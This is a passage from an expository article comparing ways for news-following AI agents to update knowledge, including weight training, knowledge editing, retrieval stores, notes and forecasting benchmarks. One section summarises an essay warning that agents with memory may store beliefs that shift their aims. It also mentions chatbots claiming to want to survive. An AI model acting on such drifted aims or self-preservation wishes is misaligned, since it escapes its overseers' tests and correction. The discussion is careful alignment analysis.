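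But the model learned all the articles as one batch, and no later article corrected an earlier one. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on three tasks one after another without it forgetting how to do the earlier ones, but those tasks were skills, such as choosing the right software tool.

### When the next fact arrives

An agent that follows the news would have to keep learning. In *Nenex*, a 2023 proposal for a personal wiki, Gwern recommends dynamic evaluation, an older technique that trains the model on each piece of text as it arrives.

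In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how well facts survive this kind of sequence. They trained Qwen3 4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

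After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 when trained with repetition and 46% when trained with varied examples. Versions of self-distillation similar to the one Shenfeld's team used scored 27% and 31%, so the best method for a single batch did worse here than plain training on varied examples. The model's small size may explain part of the gap, because Shenfeld's team also found that self-distillation works poorly with small models.

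How long the model remembered a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught it later facts. Accuracy on the original fact was about 8% after they taught ten later facts by repetition, and about 46% after they taught them with varied examples. Changing how they taught the original fact made no clear difference. A news agent trained by repetition on one day's news could therefore lose what it learned the day before, even if the earlier training used varied examples.

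Traces of the lost facts remained in the model. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact but still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training. The median case kept 69% of the initial increase. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact. For example, a model might answer a question about the ferry with something about the minister's resignation.

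Training the model on 20 invented facts also lowered its score on 100 unrelated questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and formatting, from 81.0% to 62.3%, even when the training examples were varied. The facts deliberately contradicted common knowledge, so most news might do less harm, but 20 facts is a tiny amount of news.

### Changing fewer weights

One way to limit the damage is to train a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

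$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers. At rank 128, they contain about a million. Gwern doubted that such small add-ons could hold a large body of facts. In the tests by Öncel and colleagues, the smallest add-ons fell slightly short of full training, but those with a rank of at least 128 roughly matched it. The add-ons saved memory but not time. A developer can also remove an add-on that turns out badly, since the original weights stay intact.

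Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limited the changes in a different way. Their model has a layer with a million memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. The software looks for slots that matter for the new text but not for text in general. It gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1},$$

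where $c(i)$ counts how often the new text used the slot, $|B|$ is the number of samples of general text, and $n_i$ is how many of those samples used it. The software then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the test on single facts.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on a separate set of questions then fell by 89% with full training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. The experiment used a model with only 1.3 billion weights and did not test news.

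Most existing models don't have such a layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to an already trained model with half a billion weights and reported that the model learned new facts with little forgetting.

The order of the training text can also reduce the training needed for later updates. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes extra training for Gemma 2 9B on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. The model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. When the researchers later overwrote facts, a model trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many steps as the one trained in chronological order.

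### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact without training on a body of text. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$ represents the subject, such as the ferry accident, and $Wk$ is what the table returns. The simplest change that makes it return a new value $v$ is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

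Multiplying by $k$ confirms that $W'k = v$. ROME uses a refined version of this update that disturbs other subjects less. But the edit still shifts the result for any subject whose numbers overlap with $k$, and the shifts add up over hundreds of edits.

The formula also explains why editing loses history. Tuesday's edit makes the table return 19 for the ferry accident. The table has only one value for each $k$, so Wednesday's edit replaces the 19 with 17. Adding a date to the sentence helps only if the date changes $k$. ROME calculates $k$ at the last word of the subject, and the model processes text from left to right, so a date later in the sentence doesn't affect $k$. A memory store can keep both tolls because each has its own record.

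### Weights against retrieval on two years of facts

Liu and colleagues, who designed the retrieval system Chronos, built a benchmark that compares these approaches. It contains 513 dated facts from Wikipedia, covering January 2024 to October 2025 and ten areas such as politics, company leadership and natural disasters. It has 111 questions about earlier history and 790 about the recent facts. Of the questions about recent facts, 513 need one fact, 218 need several dates for the same subject, and 59 combine different subjects. The researchers also used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check general ability.

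They tried four ways of changing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, whose knowledge ends in December 2023. Besides ROME and LoRA, they used MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, and WISE, which makes its edits in a separate copy of part of the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ReAct lets the model search repeatedly.

| Method | Before 2024 | One recent fact | Several dates | Several subjects | General |
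|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| ReAct retrieval | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

LoRA was the only one of the four methods that taught the model many recent facts. It lowered the model's scores by about 11 points on older history and 5 on general questions, and the model could rarely combine the facts it had learned. ROME destroyed most of the model's older knowledge and taught it nothing useful. WISE did no damage, but the model answered questions about recent events no better than before.

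Plain retrieval scored as badly as ROME on older history, but for a different reason. The prompt told the model to use only the retrieved facts, and the collection contained nothing from before 2024. The model still had its own knowledge, and a different instruction could have let it use that knowledge.

Better training would probably narrow the gap between LoRA and retrieval. Liu and colleagues used a rank of only 8, while Öncel's team recommends at least 128. The results with paraphrases and self-distillation suggest that a model can learn far more from the same facts. It's less clear that better training would help with questions about several dates, where plain retrieval was almost ten times as accurate as LoRA.

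Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss of history by asking a model who was the world's richest person on five dates in 2024. After the WISE edits, the model answered "Elon Musk" every time, which was right for two of the dates. They conclude that the latest edit had overwritten the earlier ones. That may be true, but Musk was also the richest person on 1 January 2024, just after the model's knowledge ends, and WISE barely changed the model's scores. The edits may therefore have had no effect on these answers.

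### Keeping facts out of the weights

By contrast, developers train limited memory language models from the start to look facts up instead of memorising them. The first version, described in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), moved facts into a database of subjects, relations and objects. Yoav Artzi, whose laboratory at Cornell University works on these models, calls that version brittle in a July 2026 post (Artzi (2026), in *Updates*).

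Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Co-LMLM*. Before training, software marks the factual phrases in the text. Training rewards the model for producing a marker where a fact should go, but not for predicting the factual phrase itself. When the trained model produces a marker, the software uses the model's internal state at that point as a search query, finds the closest entry in the store, and inserts that entry's text into the answer. Every entry is tied to a source document, so a reader can check where a fact came from.

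Their larger model has 360 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. With a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, it answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, answered 1.3%. When the researchers switched off the store, their model's score fell to 0.5%.

A developer removes a fact by deleting its entries from the database. In a standard test of forgetting, this worked without reducing the model's usefulness. But some knowledge still gets into the weights. On a test of completing factual statements, the model scored 33.3% without the database, compared with 54.5% with it. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) therefore examines separately what a model can still produce from its weights and from its database after a deletion.

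Adding news requires no training. The software marks the facts in an article and runs the model over the text once to create the search keys. Facts that change would still cause trouble. If successive reports put the death toll at 12, 19 and 17, the words "the ferry accident killed" would produce nearly the same key for each, and the system inserts only the closest match. Someone would have to retire the old tolls, just as in any other store. Feldman and colleagues mostly tested Wikipedia-style facts, and they acknowledge that if the model were trained further, the index would have to be adapted to it.

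### Updating, inspecting, correcting and deleting

For an agent that has to handle corrections, a separate store has practical advantages at every stage.

| Task | Weights | Memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fact | Run training, preferably on many rewordings | Write a record, which the next search can find |
| Inspect it | Ask the model questions and infer what it learned | Read the record and, if the store kept it, the source |
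| Correct it | Train again, at some risk to other facts | Retire the old record and add a new one |
| Delete it | Train or edit again, possibly leaving traces | Delete the record and any copies or summaries |

Deletion is the hardest of these to do in the weights, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment by Ali Holmov and colleagues in which switching off less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the factual edits made with ROME and MEMIT. A removable LoRA add-on avoids this problem, but if it contains a whole day's news, removing one false report means removing the rest of that day's news too.

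The weights keep one important advantage, which is that the model can use what it learned without first deciding to look for it.

### Written notes instead of weight updates

Some writers on AI argue that good notes can replace most updates to a model's weights during use. They call this prosaic continual learning. After each task, the model writes short notes that stay in its context window in every later session, and detailed documentation to open when needed. When the developer releases a better model, it inherits both and condenses them. Improvements in reasoning come from the new release, so the old model never has to change its weights.

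For example, an agent might have a context window of 1 million tokens and need half of it for its current task. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the agent does ten tasks a day, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days.

The calculation is correct, but the next 50 days are harder because the old notes are still there. Suppose a new model arrives every $T$ days and condenses all the notes to a fraction $f$ of their length. Over many releases, the notes approach a maximum of $10{,}000\,T/(1-f)$ tokens. They fit in 500,000 tokens only if

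$$T \le 50\,(1-f).$$

If each new model halves the notes, a new model has to come out every 25 days. If releases were 50 days apart, each new model would have to clear all the notes, by deleting them or moving them into the documentation, unless the context window also grew.

The budget is also far too small for general news. A daily allowance of 10,000 tokens spread over 2,800 articles is fewer than four tokens per article. At 50 tokens per article, the space would run out in less than four days. Nearly all the news would have to go into the documentation, which is a memory store with the usual problems of retrieval and outdated records. The notes could still hold a short list of important changes, such as new ministers, which the model would then see even when nothing prompted a search. The agent could drop notes on older news that each new release had learned in training.

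Critics reply that notes pass on information but not everything that comes from learning. They imagine a group of models that works without outside help for the equivalent of a century and invents new fields of science. Without weight updates, each model would start every session having never worked with the new ideas. It would have to relearn them from notes before it could build on them, and the critics doubt that any context window is long enough for that.

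Most news, such as a new minister's name or a corrected death toll, fits easily in a note and doesn't require this kind of learning. The objection is stronger for the judgement people develop by following a subject for years. A reporter who has covered shipping for a decade may sense that an early report of a collision is wrong without being able to write down why.

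## What remembered news adds to an agent's abilities

Forecasting is a good way to measure how much an agent gains from following the news. If someone asks on Tuesday whether the transport minister will resign by the weekend, no article contains the answer yet. The agent has to combine what it knows about similar cases with this week's reports, and it should change its estimate as new reports arrive. The forecasts don't affect the outcomes, so researchers can compare many agents by replaying the same weeks of news to each. FutureSim, by Goel and colleagues, does this with the news of early 2026 and cites a decade of research in which expert human forecasters became more accurate by continually revising their estimates.

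### Scoring a forecast

Most of these tests use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of yes and $o$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. If an agent says on Tuesday that the minister has a 30% chance of resigning, and the minister resigns on Thursday, that forecast scores $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$. If the agent raises its estimate to 60% on Wednesday, the new forecast scores 0.16. An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

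The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If the true probability is $q$ and the agent reports $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The agent can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when $p = q$. An agent that exaggerates its confidence therefore does worse on average.

When a question has several possible answers, researchers usually add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every answer, so the worst possible score is 2. This method gives a yes-or-no question twice the score that the simple formula does, which makes it hard to compare scores between tests that use different formulas.

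FutureSim's questions have no fixed list of answers. The agent names up to five answers itself and gives each a probability. Goel and colleagues turn the score around so that higher is better:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \sum_{o \in \Omega \cup \{y\}} \big(p(o) - \mathbf{1}[o=y]\big)^2.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of answers the agent named, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\mathbf{1}[o=y]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If the agent didn't name the correct answer, that answer's probability counts as zero. This Brier skill score is 1 for complete confidence in the correct answer, 0 for making no forecast, and −1 for complete confidence in a wrong answer.

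Suppose agents were asked which team would win the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. An agent that gave 55% to the Seahawks, 25% to the Chiefs and 10% to the 49ers scores $1 - 0.2025 - 0.0625 - 0.01 = 0.725$. An agent that gave 55% to the Chiefs, 20% to the Bills, 15% to the Seahawks and 10% to the 49ers scores −0.075. The second agent included the Seahawks in its forecast, but it would have scored higher by making no forecast.

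### Three months of news in FutureSim

Goel and colleagues used language models to write questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. They removed questions that were too easy, unclear or already answerable, which left 330 with outcomes between 1 January and 28 March 2026. One question was who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. About half of the questions concerned international politics or war, and nearly a quarter concerned sports.

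The simulation starts on 24 December 2025. On each simulated day, the agent can search the articles published so far and revise any of its forecasts before moving to the next day. When the outcome of a question becomes known, the agent sees the correct answer and its own score. Nobody tells it which questions to work on. In one run, GPT-5.5, the best agent, took about 4,000 actions and used 12.4 million tokens, and its software condensed the context window several times.

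GPT-5.5's top answer was correct for only about 25% of the questions, partly because the questions were hard. Goel and colleagues found that for 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four best models gave a correct final answer. GPT-5.5 was also overconfident. It gave 27.4% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%.

With their standard software, the three open-weight models had Brier skill scores below zero, so they would have done better to make no forecasts. Their scores rose above zero with software that Goel and colleagues designed for the task. This software gave the agent separate notes for each question and a collection of general lessons, and required it to update both at the end of each day. But it also included guidance on how to forecast and showed the agent how much room was left in its context window, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of memory.

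### The gain from fresh articles

Goel and colleagues measured the value of new articles by withholding them. GPT-5.5 could still search articles from before the start date but received no new ones during the three months. Its final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when the news arrived daily, a difference of about 23 questions.

Without fresh news, the agent's Brier skill score ended below zero. The agent kept revisiting its forecasts and became more confident in them without new evidence. Frequent revision is therefore harmful when the agent has nothing new to consider.

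*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with 12 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models forecast 230 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and repeated each forecast on several dates between March and May 2026. Tools for searching a dated news archive, reading articles and running calculations improved the Brier score of all 12 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.650 to 0.554, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.698 to 0.564.

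In this comparison, the models started afresh on each date and kept no notes. Even so, models with the tools made better forecasts as an event went on. Their average score (lower is better) was 0.670 over the earliest third of the dates and 0.606 over the latest third. Without the tools, it stayed close to 0.769. Scores improved more when there was more new evidence, falling from one date to the next by an average of 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most and 0.007 in the quarter with the least. So an agent can benefit a great deal from dated news without remembering what it thought before, provided it can search the archive again.

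An agent's forecasts depend as much on the articles its search finds as on the model that reads them. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions every two days in September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to several models. Changing the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. In cases where the models did much worse than the betting market, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the search results.

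Tests like these overstate the value of reading if later news gets into the archive. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, the results all but revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions, even though they had set the search services to return only earlier pages. Goel and colleagues had the same problem with the Brave search service during a trial of FutureSim. On the simulated 30 January, a search returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medallists of an Olympic ski race held in February, because someone had updated the page without changing its date.

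### The gain from saved notes

An agent that can search the news may still benefit from its own notes. When Goel and colleagues removed three models' ability to write and retrieve notes in FutureSim, all three did worse. The agents had used notes to record what they found, the reasons for their forecasts, and what they learned once outcomes were known. Notes also made their forecasts more stable. When a search returned weak or old evidence, an agent with notes often kept a sensible estimate, while an agent without them reasoned from scratch and moved too far towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

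An experiment from October 2026 had a different result. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including several members of the Forecast-Dojo team, used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, on 1,028 past events. On each of several dates before an event's outcome, the model searched the archive and made a forecast, with higher rewards for better Brier scores. In one version, the model started afresh on each date. In the other, it recorded its current estimate, the evidence and any open questions in a notebook, which it received again on the next date.

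Training raised the model's accuracy on the Forecast-Dojo events from 41.6% to 50.5% without the notebook and to 49.3% with it. The 95% confidence intervals, 45.3% to 55.9% and 43.7% to 54.7%, overlap almost completely, so the notebook may have made no difference. The version with the notebook also did slightly worse on FutureX, another collection of questions about upcoming events, scoring 55.2% compared with 57.9%.

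Ye and colleagues suggest that the notebook didn't help because training didn't reward the model for writing useful notes. The reward on each date depended only on that day's forecast, so if a note written on Monday improved Thursday's forecast, the reward went to the steps the model took on Thursday. But AgeMem's training rewards the decision to save a fact if the fact later helps the model answer correctly.

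This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and they did not test it. In the Forecast-Dojo experiments, Ye's team gave the same kind of notebook to the 12 models without any of this training. The notebook improved the Brier score for six of them and worsened it for the other six. The table shows some of these results along with one from ForecastGym. Lower scores are better, and ForecastGym uses the simple formula for yes-or-no questions, so its scores are on a smaller scale.

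| Model | Test | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | Forecast-Dojo | 0.626 | 0.630 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | FutureX | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Forecast-Dojo | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | Forecast-Dojo | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Forecast-Dojo | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecast-Dojo | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ForecastGym | 0.237 | 0.228 |

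Even GPT-5.6 Sol improved mostly because it gave fewer unusable answers, not because its judgement got much better. Without the notebook, 4.49% of its answers were unusable, for example because they had the wrong format, and Ye's team replaced these with equal probabilities for all options. With the notebook, only 0.53% were unusable. On questions where both versions gave a usable answer, their scores were almost the same.

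Notes save money. The five commercial models in Forecast-Dojo cost between 8% and 33% less per forecast with the notebook, and GPT-5.5's cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90. Savings were largest when little had changed since the last forecast date, probably because the agent could rely on its earlier research. Tao and colleagues found that an agent with notes scored about as well as one that reread all the evidence so far, while using half as many input tokens. As in Forecast-Dojo, the notes mainly made forecasts steadier.

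The different set-ups probably explain much of the disagreement about accuracy. In Forecast-Dojo, the agent works on one question at a time and can redo its research on every date. Everything it read before is still in the archive, so it loses little by forgetting. A FutureSim agent follows 330 questions for three months and can't research them all again every day. It also sees which of its earlier forecasts were wrong, and without notes it has no convenient way to keep what it learned from them. An agent that follows the news in general is closer to the FutureSim agent.

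An agent's notes may also matter more than how much it reads. Across the 12 Forecast-Dojo models, those that recorded more new evidence in their notebooks improved more over the course of an event. The rank correlation with improvement was 0.74 for new evidence recorded, 0.49 for articles opened and 0.31 for searches. But a stronger model may both take better notes and make better forecasts, so the notes may not have caused the improvement.

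### When old forecasts and notes get in the way

Goel and colleagues also tested whether agents can recover from a bad start. They replaced every agent's first forecasts with those of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model in FutureSim, and reran the simulation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the forecasts by similar amounts. GLM 5.1 improved them less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved them at all. After three months, no agent had reached a Brier skill score of zero, even though they could all see their forecasts losing points as outcomes became known. The stronger agents had scored above zero when they started with their own forecasts.

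Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents became anchored to the starting forecasts. The software's instructions may have made this worse, because agents were not supposed to forecast a question again from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. That rule is sensible when the existing forecasts are good, but these agents could inherit poor ones. Scores did rise quickly on the 46 questions that every agent revised at least once, although new evidence was probably also strongest for those questions.

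In another test, GPT-5.5 received each question separately, one day before its outcome, without seeing an earlier forecast. Its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% when it followed all the questions day by day. It eventually had access to the same news in both tests, so following a story from the start gave it no advantage. Anchoring on earlier forecasts could explain part of the gap, but so could having only one question to consider at a time. Its Brier skill score was no better, because it divided the probability poorly among the possible answers.

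Notes can mislead an agent in a similar way. In several models' records, Goel and colleagues found that the agent treated explanations and lessons from its own memory as hard truths, which led to overconfident mistakes. Suppose that on Monday the agent guesses from an early report and writes that the minister is safe because the collision was the captain's fault. On Thursday morning, it may read the note as established fact and forget that it depended on a cause investigators have since rejected. The supersession rule would retire the record of the collision but leave the conclusion about the minister in place.

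An agent could reduce this risk by storing evidence separately from its own conclusions. For important questions, it could occasionally make a new forecast from the evidence alone and compare it with the old one. This would take more work than updating the old forecast, so the agent would save less work by keeping notes.

### The gain from saved lessons

A forecasting agent can also save general lessons, such as which signs to look for and when to be less confident. These lessons could help it forecast the next resignation, unlike a note about one minister.

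Chang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastCompass*, built a memory that stores only lessons. In their example, a question about an app's future ranking, a useful lesson is to check whether the app has been climbing recently, whether the app store is featuring it, and what its competitors are doing. An ordinary memory might instead record that the app has a well-known brand, many downloads and good reviews. These facts hardly change from week to week, so they are little help in predicting whether the app will rise.

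The system files its lessons by type of question. Once a week, when outcomes are known, the model reanalyzes each question using the evidence that has since appeared. It compares this analysis with its original reasoning to find what it overlooked or relied on too much, then revises the lessons for that type of question. Hindsight makes many outcomes look predictable, so the model revises the lessons over several rounds to keep only what applies to more than one event.

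Chang and colleagues tested the memory with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on FutureX and on Prophet Arena, which uses questions from prediction markets. In all four combinations, the model had a better average Brier score with the memory than without one. The memory also beat general memory systems such as Mem0, A-MEM and Graphiti, and a version of itself whose lessons stayed fixed. The main test covered only a few weeks of questions, but the advantage on FutureX continued over six more weeks.

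*ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a system that keeps facts and lessons apart. One agent plans the searches and makes the forecast. A second agent turns the search results into a short summary of the evidence, which the system uses only for the current question. The system permanently keeps two kinds of experience: written advice on how to forecast, and instructions and small programs for processing search results. It adds or changes a piece of advice only if doing so improves its score on a small set of test questions.

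The researchers then switched off learning for each kind of experience in turn. The table shows the results with Qwen3.5-Flash.

| What the system learned from past forecasts | Prophet Arena, Brier score | FutureX, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the model read the full search results | 0.206 | 33.0% |
| Only how to process evidence | 0.177 | 33.5% |
| Only how to forecast | 0.166 | 38.9% |
| Both | 0.147 | 41.1% |

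On FutureX, nearly all of the gain depended on the advice about forecasting. On Prophet Arena, both kinds of experience made a clear difference. Even the results with only one kind include a benefit from summarising the evidence, since the comparison system had to read all of it in full. General memory systems did less well. With the same model, Mem0 scored 0.211 on Prophet Arena, slightly worse than using the full search results.

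Saved lessons helped more consistently in ForecastCompass and ForeDreamer than saved facts did in the notebook experiments. But both teams used small or older models, which may benefit more from written advice. A strong model may already check an app's recent momentum without being told. Each team also designed both the lessons and the comparison, and neither tested its system on the FutureSim questions, where an agent must manage hundreds of forecasts at once.

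### Writing down a belief and updating it

An agent also needs to keep track of its conclusions while it researches a single question. After several searches, its context window contains long articles, repeated reports and its own earlier reasoning. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the model writes a short summary at each step that includes a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions.

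Murphy tested this on 400 forecasts from late 2025. Half were on questions from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, and for these the model also saw the current market estimate. The scores below are ordinary Brier scores, converted from Murphy's scale. Repeating the market estimate scored 0.034.

| Model | Without the written belief | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
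| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Without the written belief, all three models did worse than the market estimate they had been shown. With it, the two Gemini models did better than the market, while the change for GPT-5.4 was small enough to be due to chance. The written belief made little difference to the Gemini models on the other half of the questions, which were about data series such as share prices.

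Murphy doesn't know why only the Gemini models benefited, but their forecasts became steadier. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same market question five times, the typical spread of its answers fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. GPT-5.4's spread rose slightly.

In this method, the model chooses each new probability by judgement. Murphy also tried to calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. For each set of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the answer were yes, $r_t(1)$, and if it were no, $r_t(0)$. If $b_0$ is the starting probability and $b_T$ the probability after $T$ searches, then

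$$\log\frac{b_T}{1-b_T} = \log\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ controls how strongly the evidence counts. It should usually be below 1, because search results often repeat each other. If 30 outlets carry the same agency report, they don't amount to 30 pieces of evidence. Suppose the agent gives the minister a 30% chance of resigning, and then finds reports that it rates 8 for a resignation and 3 for no resignation. Its estimate rises to 51% with $\alpha = 1$, but only to 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$, the best value for several versions in Murphy's tests.

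On 80 questions, the best version of this calculation scored 0.117, which was better than the starting estimates' 0.136 but worse than the 0.088 from the model's own judgement of the same evidence. The calculation did worse even though it had an advantage, because Murphy chose $\alpha$ using the same questions. The ratings are probably at fault, since Bayes' rule works only as well as the numbers that go into it.

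A model can have the evidence in a summary and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In five attempts, a model estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one attempt, it kept its estimate at 65% through several searches, then lowered it to 28% at the last step, when it took into account that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The model missed this in the other four attempts, and the average forecast was 57%. The site did not make the change in time.

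A newer paper, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit for another model. The model decides when to write its summary. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the question and the summary alone. On 126 Polymarket questions with outcomes known by early September 2026, this improved the Brier score of Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion weights, from 0.221 to 0.193 without training. After training, the score was 0.147, better than GPT-5.5's 0.205 with ordinary search.

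Chai and colleagues rewarded the model for how it did its research, regardless of whether its forecasts came true. Another model graded each stage of the research, and part of the grade depended on whether the summary kept the supporting and conflicting evidence without inventing anything. This rewarded good notes directly, which AlphaBet's training did not do. The experiment doesn't yet show that such a reward would fix AlphaBet's notebook, because Chai's summaries last for only one forecast and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of grading them.

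### Learning on the job, and learning new aims

The argument for memory extends beyond forecasting. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares a model without memory to a person who can't form new memories. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) Such a person could follow written instructions for simple office tasks, but nearly every job has details that people learn on the job. Someone who enters data all day comes to recognise the common errors, and a remark such as "watch that these two fields aren't reversed" is enough to prevent many more. A supervisor would have to put every such detail into the instructions for a worker without memory.

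Memory also saves an agent from solving the same problem twice. If it has worked out how a shipping register names its vessels, it can look up the next ship at once, without repeating the reasoning or risking a different answer. The essay predicts that companies will add memory to agents because it makes them more useful and valuable. The lessons in ForecastCompass and ForeDreamer are a small example of this kind of learning.

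The essay's main concern is what else an agent might learn. A belief is worth storing only if it could change what the agent does. Most new beliefs just help an agent pursue its existing aims, but some change how it understands those aims. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent trained to avoid harming people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people too, and store that conclusion in memory. The rule in its weights would be the same, but the agent would apply it very differently.

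Beliefs that shift an agent's aims would be difficult to filter out of its memory. While working, an agent might reach beliefs such as "File these reports in this folder" and "AI agents are a kind of person", and no simple test separates the useful ones from those that shift its aims. Testing a model before release would also miss the problem, because the belief appears only later. An agent that reads the news could form such a belief from an ordinary opinion article, even if nobody wrote it to influence machines.

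The evidence for this is much weaker than for forecasting. The essay mentions chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but with the caveat that these reports were not examined closely. Some of them involved no lasting memory. Reflection might also make an agent's values more consistent, which could be good or bad depending on the values it settles on.

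FutureSim provides evidence for one step of the argument. Its agents wrote down tentative conclusions and later acted on them as if they were certain. Those conclusions were about elections and football matches, and nothing suggests that the agents' aims changed. The essay proposes testing directly whether values shift when agents with memory form new beliefs in a simulated world made of text. The test wouldn't require very capable agents, and researchers could run it with existing memory systems.

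## Tracing a stored claim back to its source

An agent that finds "a collision caused the accident" in its memory can't tell from the sentence whether investigators established it, a port official suspected it, or the agent itself guessed it earlier. To find out, it needs the claim's provenance, a record of where the claim came from and how it has changed since.

### What a record needs

Anyone who wants to check a record later needs more than the claim and a date. Monday's record of the cause might look like this:

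| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A collision caused the ferry accident |
| Who made the claim, and how firmly | A port official, as a suspicion |
| Source | The news agency's report, read on a local newspaper's website |
| Published | Monday, 14:10 |
| Stored | Monday, 15:00 |
| Supporting passage | The exact sentence from the report |
| Written by | The agent's extraction model |
| Derived from | The article only, no other records |

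The source field names the agency as well as the newspaper, because the newspaper only reprinted the report. The passage lets a reader compare the claim with the original wording. The last two fields show whether the software took the claim from an article or the agent inferred it from its other records.

The World Wide Web Consortium published a standard vocabulary for describing the provenance of information in 2013, but tests of whether agents keep track of provenance are incomplete. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that covers the whole chain. They also distinguish what influenced a conclusion from what supports it. A false record can cause an agent to act without justifying the action, so a log of everything the agent read before it answered doesn't show which parts justify the answer.

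### How a rumour turns into a fact

When memory systems shorten text, they may cut phrases such as "a witness said" as unnecessary. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which an agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and its memory stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." Nothing in the stored version shows that the claim was hearsay. After a rewrite like this, a rumour, a quotation and the agent's own guess all look alike.

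Losses of this kind made up 55% of the faulty records from conversations with hearsay, but only 7% of those from business email. News probably falls between the two, because news agencies state many facts without attribution but usually attribute the first explanation of an accident.

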